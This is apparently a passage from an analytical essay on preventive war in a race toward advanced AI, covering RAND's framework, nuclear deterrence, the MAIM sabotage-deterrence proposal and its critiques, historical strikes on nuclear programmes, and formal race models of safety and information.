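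To make a believable promise of restraint, the United States would also have to give up the option of coercing a rival, which it might want to keep. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would gain from avoiding a war with a near-equal, even if it would probably win.

### When the rival's effort is hidden

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts by itself, as when a country's population grows. But a state can often choose whether to start a weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include this choice in their model in *Known Unknowns* (2014), and it changes the result. If the declining state can see exactly what its rival is doing, it can threaten to attack as soon as a dangerous programme begins. The rival never starts one, because it would lose the programme and suffer a war as well. The prospect of a large shift in power then leads to peace, provided the threat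 is believable.

When the declining state sees only imperfect signals of what its rival is doing, the rival may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Because the declining state knows this, a lack of evidence no longer reassures it, and it may attack on suspicion alone. Some of these attacks will hit states that were not building a weapon. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the invasion of Iraq.

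They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against an innocent rival. Suppose a rival's finished secret project would do the declining state four times as much harm as attacking to stop it would. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that the project exists is above 25%, so up to three in four attacks could be mistakes. If new weapons halve the harm the state suffers by attacking, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and up to seven in eight attacks could be mistakes. As with the warning signs of a hidden data centre, the share of mistakes depends heavily on how many suspects are innocent.

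The risk of detection still discourages some projects. If the rival would gain as much from a successful secret project as it would lose from an attack, and the declining state attacks only when it discovers a project, the rival has no reason to start one that is more likely than not to be discovered.

AI fits this theory imperfectly. A secret push to automate research resembles a secret bomb programme, because a government can choose to start one and outsiders may not see it. But companies also improve AI to earn money, and a state that stopped them would give up much economic growth. That part of the shift in power looks more like the economic growth in the older models, which a threat of attack cannot easily prevent. Transparency would help most where a state could abandon the dangerous part of its AI work and keep the rest. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks,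 Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies on threats of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance.

### RAND's four variables

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how strong these pressures would be if companies or states came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They treat this as a political question and assume that technical progress continues. Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable (quoted in Clark (2025), *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

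The expected shift is *D* in the simple model, but its speed and duration matter as well as its size. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up. Follower AI models trail the leading ones by four to eight months, which gives some support to this less alarming view, though that estimate comes from models that companies chose to release.

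An attack also has to work. The simple model assumes that victory settles the matter permanently, whereas an attack on data centres might only buy time. With *d* = 0.9, delaying domination by two years is worth

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

of what it would be worth to prevent it for good. Copies of the model weights could survive elsewhere, and researchers would remember their methods. The rival would probably rebuild in secret. An attack that came just before an intelligence explosion could still be worth a great deal, if two years were enough for the attacker to finish its own.

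Attacking first can bring retaliation, a wider war, lost trade and the anger of other countries. A defender can make an attack both more harmful to the attacker and less effective. RAND suggests building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress towards AGI does not depend on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a US strategy on resilience, with the aim of neither winning the race nor slowing it. Dispersal would make attacks less tempting, but it would also make a rival's computing power harder to count.

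The last variable is how leaders expect a stronger rival to behave. If they think war is inevitable, they may prefer to fight it early. They may also prefer this if they expect peace on terrible terms, and RAND counts excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict. In the early twentieth century, few British leaders thought war with the United States was inevitable, which is partly why Britain did not fight to stop it from becoming the stronger power.

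Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find an attack more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The second conclusion follows because the state with AGI may be able to attack more successfully and at lower cost, even though the state without it has more to fear. If *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the leader gains by attacking once it expects its chance of winning to fall by just 0.02. A laggard with an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.45 gains only if it expects something much worse than losing its share of the prize.

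The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the nearest historical test, and the United States let it end without attacking. A few prominent people called for preventive war in the late 1940s, but the government never adopted the idea, and NSC-68, a major policy paper, rejected it in April 1950. It estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. An AGI monopoly might be more useful than the atomic one, and more obviously temporary, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb to come years later than it did.

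### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons reduce the pressure for preventive war in two ways. They expose an attacker to devastating retaliation, and they make decline less frightening, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate however far behind it falls. Advanced AI could remove the second effect if it let one state disarm another. Until then, an attacker would still face nuclear retaliation, but a state that was falling behind would also fear losing everything later.

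Fearon thinks a state is unlikely to gain by attacking first. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI would first have to make possible either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. If an enemy had 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be

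$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

A very intelligent system could improve a state's plan to attack first, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success. The defender can also add decoys or choose a submarine's route at random, and an AI system cannot predict a random choice that it cannot observe.

An attacker might instead use cyberattacks to disable the enemy's command system. Fearon replies that states already keep these systems partly disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. The effects of a cyberattack on communications would also wear off, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

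Missile defence has similar problems. Warheads can manoeuvre unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, apparently in part because it worries about US missile defences. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

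Fearon argues that great wealth would not overcome the problem either. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side willing to run the greater risk can win. A country that AI had made immensely rich would still have to accept more risk than a weaker one fighting for its survival.

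He admits that AI could weaken deterrence before countermeasures restored it. This problem is more serious in a fast takeoff than he allows. Submarines take years to build, and a state might not know that it needs more of them if its rival's progress is secret. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. Hidden bombs in foreign cities might restore deterrence, but they would create many new ways for a nuclear war to start by accident.

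Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable. They mention a comparison between humans speculating about a superintelligence and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon partly anticipates this objection. He argues that if we allow AI any power that the laws of physics permit, we can imagine unlimited threats and have no way to choose a policy.

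Fearon's argument is strongest where the obstacle is missing information, because greater intelligence cannot replace facts that nobody has observed. It is weaker where secrecy depends on people, because he concedes he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the staff who control its weapons, though he considers such mind control fanciful.

He thinks AI would not help a state conquer a nuclear power or coerce it over its vital interests. But better targeting could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which AI might help disable nearby US forces. Governments could fear such a loss even if their own survival was never in doubt.

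### What leaders would have to believe

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis or the start of a war, when each side might fear that the other is about to strike.

Scepticism about AI would therefore help to keep the peace. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would run into many of the obstacles that make decisive victory difficult in major wars. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. It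 also predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, so this scepticism might not survive clear evidence of a takeoff.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China understands it, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force before it succeeds. Without such an advantage, the United States would have much less to gain by racing.

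Their argument is persuasive against anyone who expects both a decisive advantage and a passive rival. It does not show that an attack is likely, because a rival might share those assumptions and still have no attack that would work with consequences it could bear. A government could also race because it fears that the other side will reach superintelligence first, even if it would prefer that nobody did. That fear is a weaker reason to race if the other side is not racing, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race.

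Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that preventive war would follow. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Those reasons would be weaker if one side's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a state might then risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, as the United States did in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

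Some American analysts already discuss attacking first. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, examines the choices policymakers would face in the different phases of AGI's emergence. Its analyst Jacob Stokes has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the US government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centres involved before China succeeded. RAND considers this kind of attack, meant to prevent a monopoly, relatively less likely. Such proposals could make Chinese leaders more likely to see conflict as inevitable and to hide or disperse their data centres.

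Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fearon's 1995 article describes a related commitment problem, in which a state that gives up strategically valuable territory also weakens its position in every later negotiation. The United States and China already disagree about Taiwan's status. If either came to think that control of the island's chip factories would decide who reached superintelligence first, it would have less room to compromise in a crisis.

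## Threatened sabotage as a deterrent

A government willing to sabotage a rival's AI project might gain more by saying so in advance, because the rival could then decide not to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

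MAIM is meant to deter any state from trying to reach superintelligence alone. If such a project succeeded, the state running it could dominate every other country. If the developers lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project.

The threatened measures escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage, then covertly disrupt the rival's training runs. It would then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step before the next began.

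The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state instead disrupts a project before it is complete. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that the saboteur need not be identified, since a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to start.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. They think a crude form of it already exists, because a capable state can easily spy on and disrupt large AI projects. To make it stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and develop ways to inspect data centres. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them so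 heavily that it alarms rivals.

### Where the red line would be

A deterrent threat needs a red line, an action that would trigger the threatened response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people.

Anthropic's figures show how hard it would be to tell when a company had reached that point. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose quickly during 2026, while people still supervised the work. If the share keeps rising, a foreign government would have to decide whether to act at 50%, at 90% or only when people stop supervising. A developer could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

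David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that this line may be too close to the danger. Ordinary programming models could begin doing automated research with little warning, and the resulting intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, the explosion would take months or years. If it turned out to be faster, states could agree on an earlier line.

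They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a vague threat is easier to enforce when both sides can see what has happened, as they could in a national blackout. Rivals might not be able to detect automated research inside a company.

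Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments can observe both more easily than they can observe research. Drawing the line there would turn MAIM from a way of managing advanced AI into a way of preventing it, which would delay AI's benefits. It would also prohibit things companies now do every day. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that governments regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. An early line would be clear, but a threat to bomb a new data centre would be less credible than a threat to stop an intelligence explosion.

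### Whether spies could tell when to act

Estimates of a rival's AI capability from its hardware can be wrong by more than a year of progress. A government relying on MAIM would need better evidence, because it might have to use that evidence to justify an attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They feared that each side would examine the other's research with near paranoia, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

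Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that the race to superintelligence would cause these problems even without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, but as a policy MAIM also has to reduce those problems.

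They answer that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspectors in, but it can't make a believable threat until it can see whether its rival has crossed the line. The state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, and a rival would have good reason to resist it.

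Espionage is a less drastic solution, because spies inside the leading companies could learn much more than satellites can, and the companies reportedly cannot keep out a capable state. But MAIM would then depend on companies remaining easy to spy on, and the same spies could steal model weights. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

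### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons to think the threat would work. The largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily hidden underground, many laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

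Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays rather than failure. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Malware that damages hardware would have to work on different kinds of equipment belonging to different companies, and operators might switch the machines off before it spread. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programmes slowed but continued. He admits this is a small sample.

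Some arithmetic shows how much damage a long delay would require. If a rival's computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, as training compute has, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it, then the time needed to recover at the same rate of growth is

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln 4.5}\ \text{years}$$

| Share of computing destroyed | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 weeks |
| 53% | 6 months |
| 78% | 1 year |

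Recovery from a large attack would probably take longer than this, because factories could not replace so many chips at once. Further attacks would also prolong it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either the United States or China could do this much damage without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland. But a state trying only to stop one project that needs a single enormous data centre might have to disable just that site, at least until the rival moved the work elsewhere.

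### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked or sabotaged nuclear programmes several times. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel knew where it was because Iraq had declared it to the IAEA and French technicians worked there. Iraq's plans for the reactor were less certain, and some physicists who studied the design thought it was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs.

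The raid ended Iraq's most visible route to plutonium, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors failed to find until after the 1991 war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a hesitant weapons programme into a determined one. The raid also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path, so historians do not agree on how long it delayed the programme.

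Syria, by contrast, did not rebuild the reactor that Israel attacked in September 2007. It had built the reactor in secret, apparently with North Korean help. A country that depends on foreign help and has no large scientific workforce may be unable to start again, but neither description fits the United States or China.

Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. Its makers evidently knew the plant's equipment in detail. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials privately claimed that it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but outside analysts generally thought the delay was shorter. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran tightened its computer security but did not expel the nuclear inspectors, whose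 counts of centrifuges gave outsiders much of their evidence about the damage.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. Much of the intelligence was unusually good. The IAEA had been measuring Iran's uranium and estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. But Iran's intentions were in dispute, because US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

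An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country. By November the agency had been unable to verify the near-weapons-grade uranium for five months. The strikes had destroyed a lot of equipment, but outsiders now knew less about the uranium, which mattered most.

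The 2025 strikes on Iran did not bring a lasting settlement. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, this time targeting Iran's military and senior leaders, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or accept an American attack. Khrushchev showed no interest. US officials studied bombing and covert raids, but a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that an attack would only delay the programme and that the United States might not have found all the important sites. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

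China tested its first bomb on 16 October. In late August, US intelligence had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. It had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium facilities would have missed the material for the first bomb. No attack came, but China began moving vital industries inland, partly because it feared one, and later dug a plutonium plant into a mountain near Chongqing.

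### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear programme's uranium or plutonium takes years to replace if another state destroys it, whereas model weights are easy to copy, so an AI developer with a hidden backup can resume work on any suitable chips. However, a year's delay could matter much more in an AI race than in a nuclear programme if it came near the start of an intelligence explosion.

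Nuclear inspectors can also weigh a country's uranium and calculate how many bombs it would make. There is no equivalent threshold of computing power at which a country gains a decisive strategic advantage. The intentions behind a measured stock of uranium have been open to dispute, and those behind a busy data centre will be harder to judge.

The targets also differ in strength. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and China had none when the United States considered attacking it. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

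The 2026 war gave some direct evidence that countries will attack data centres. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. A site in Bahrain was also hit, though perhaps not on purpose. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a strike ten days later that hit a Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted pay for Iranian forces.

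These attacks show that data centres can be vulnerable to fairly simple weapons. They are weaker evidence about MAIM's main threat, because the sites were a short flight from Iran, the war had already started, and nobody was trying to stop an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Even a state that could sabotage a project might not deter its developer, who may as well try to complete it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that the developer loses the project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack.

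A table of payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, helps to show when this objection holds. In their account of how supporters of racing see the world, each country gets 3 if neither races, and a country that races alone gets 4. They care only about the order of these numbers, but the numbers can also serve as an example. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the racing country with *x*, then the threat deters it when

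$$4(1-q) + qx < 3$$

If a failed race leaves the country no worse off than if it had never raced, *x* is 3, and no chance of sabotage short of certainty will deter it. If *x* is 2, because the country has wasted money and made enemies, sabotage must have more than a 50% chance of success to deter it. If *x* is 0, a chance above 25% is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection from sabotage, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would convince other states that its intentions were hostile. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter the whole project, because it might steer a developer away from the riskiest methods.

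Abecassis doubts that these costs would deter leaders who expected world domination or feared that a rival would get it. To deter them, the threat would need to include punishment beyond the loss of the project, such as attacks on other industries. The attacker can make this punishment as severe as it likes, but punishment also makes a wider war more likely. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than this reasoning suggests.

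The developer must also believe that its rival would attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

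Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate how prepared states already are. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks in quiet times as well as crises, so the lower steps of the ladder need no new policy. They expect attitudes to the higher steps to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, and sabotage is self-defence.

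Other governments may not accept that argument. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel after the Osirak raid. In 1964 American leaders had a threatening rival, a known test site and far more nuclear weapons than anyone else, but they still did not attack. Threats of cyberattacks are therefore much more credible than threats of missile strikes, but cyberattacks are also the least likely to cause a long delay.

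### Whether the two sides could control escalation

MAIM's proponents rely on the escalation ladder to prevent a sudden war. China, for example, would probably start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States how seriously China took the matter. According to the Delaney review, this could leave time for negotiation even if the two countries had never agreed on a red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not require attribution, but a small attack works as a warning only if the victim understands who did it and why. If a training run fails mysteriously, the developer may blame its own software, a criminal gang or the wrong country. An attacker cannot both stay hidden and send a clear warning, so a state that keeps escalating would at some point have to reveal itself.

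The target of sabotage could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and escalation ladders. If both sides announced that they would answer the other's first step with a larger one, the escalation could lead to war.

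Retaliation can also spread to countries and companies outside the dispute. On 11 March 2026 a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS reports that the list included facilities of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre might expose all the foreign sites of the attacker's companies to retaliation. Locating data centres far from cities would save lives but would not stop retaliation from spreading in this way.

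Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM would then depend partly on leaving Russia able to sabotage American projects, which no American government is likely to accept willingly.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work as predicted by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay US AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

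$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

These are one analyst's judgements, but they help show where people disagree. Hendrycks and Khoja would put all three much higher. The RAND critics would object most to the second, because they think neither country can carry out the threat.

### Riding out a rival's progress

RAND analysts have proposed strategies that try to make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare defences against the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

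Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its data centres. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies on a standing threat to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike.

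Mazarr's case depends on a gradual takeoff. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. In those conditions, each side loses little by promising not to attack, and resilience can keep pace with new dangers. If AI research became fully automated and a lead of a few months grew into an enormous one, the promise would be much harder to keep. The side that was behind would have given up sabotage in return for defences that might no longer work.

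Resilience can also look threatening, because a country that meant to reach superintelligence without interference would build the same dispersed network of fortified data centres as one protecting itself from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would invite panic. Mazarr hopes that promises and openness would reassure the other side, though his strategy also includes concealing parts of the AI industry.

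The choice would affect how well the United States should protect its AI companies. According to Barnett and Scher, a system of threatened sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for states to watch and disrupt one another. Security at the leading companies is roughly at that level now. Delaney's review accordingly lists forgoing RAND's level 5 security among the measures for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. A government that moved its best AI research into a level 5 facility to stop theft would also remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends, giving its rivals a reason to act before the facility was ready.

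## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

MAIM requires rivals to watch each other's research, and the alternatives from RAND also call for better intelligence on foreign AI. Both assume a state will act more sensibly if it knows how far its rival has got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this knowledge can make a disaster more likely, because teams that know they are close may drop safety precautions to win.

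### A race in which safety costs speed

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

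A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not mind who wins. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes the winner.

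Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

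$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n} = \frac{2}{1 \times 2} = 1$$

Both teams therefore choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The risk of disaster is 33%. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs to cut safety only enough to make the follower give up. A leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The two teams are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time, so the leader usually has to cut safety, and the risk of disaster rises to 42%.

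The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so governments mostly have to choose between private and public information. In the last row, making information public lowers the risk.

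Publishing teams' progress raises the risk when skill matters a lot, because two strong teams that learn they are close will both take large risks. If progress stays private, only weak teams take large risks, and both teams are unlikely to be weak. When skill matters little, both teams take large risks even if progress is private, but a leader that learns its rival is some way behind can be more careful.

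The result also depends on enmity staying the same. With a *µ* of 2, publishing capabilities makes the race safer overall if it lowers enmity from 1 to below about 0.76. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

### When disclosure calms a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

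In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is less dangerous than private information in the model, unless the race is highly decisive.

A lead of a few months could be highly decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, where it would be worth far more than in a slow one. Governments therefore have more to gain from telling each other about their progress if they expect a slow explosion, and more reason to fear a close race if they expect a fast one.

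In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that it is not very capable or that the two states are only moderately hostile. Telling such a state how far behind it is should therefore do little harm.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The two sides would need a fair idea of that gap before they could agree on how much the leader should share.

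### How secrecy can invite attack

These race models concern how carefully states develop a technology, and in *Racing to the Precipice* teams cannot attack each other. When states can attack, not knowing a rival's progress becomes more dangerous, because a government may strike on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of the invasion of Iraq.

Even a mediocre inspection could prevent such an attack. In an earlier example, a warning sign left a 31% chance that a rival had a hidden project, and in another an attack was worthwhile if the chance was above 25%. Suppose inspectors then carry out a search that would find half of all real projects, and they find nothing. The chance falls to

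$$\frac{0.31 \times 0.5}{0.31 \times 0.5 + 0.69} \approx 18\%$$

and the government has no reason to attack. The inspection helps only if the cause of war is suspicion and not a real shift in power.

Disclosure can also provoke the weaker side. In October 1961, after satellite images had disproved a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Americans had less to fear, but Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to correct the imbalance.

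### Inspections that expose a target

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why states seldom agree to inspections. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that an enemy could use the information to attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

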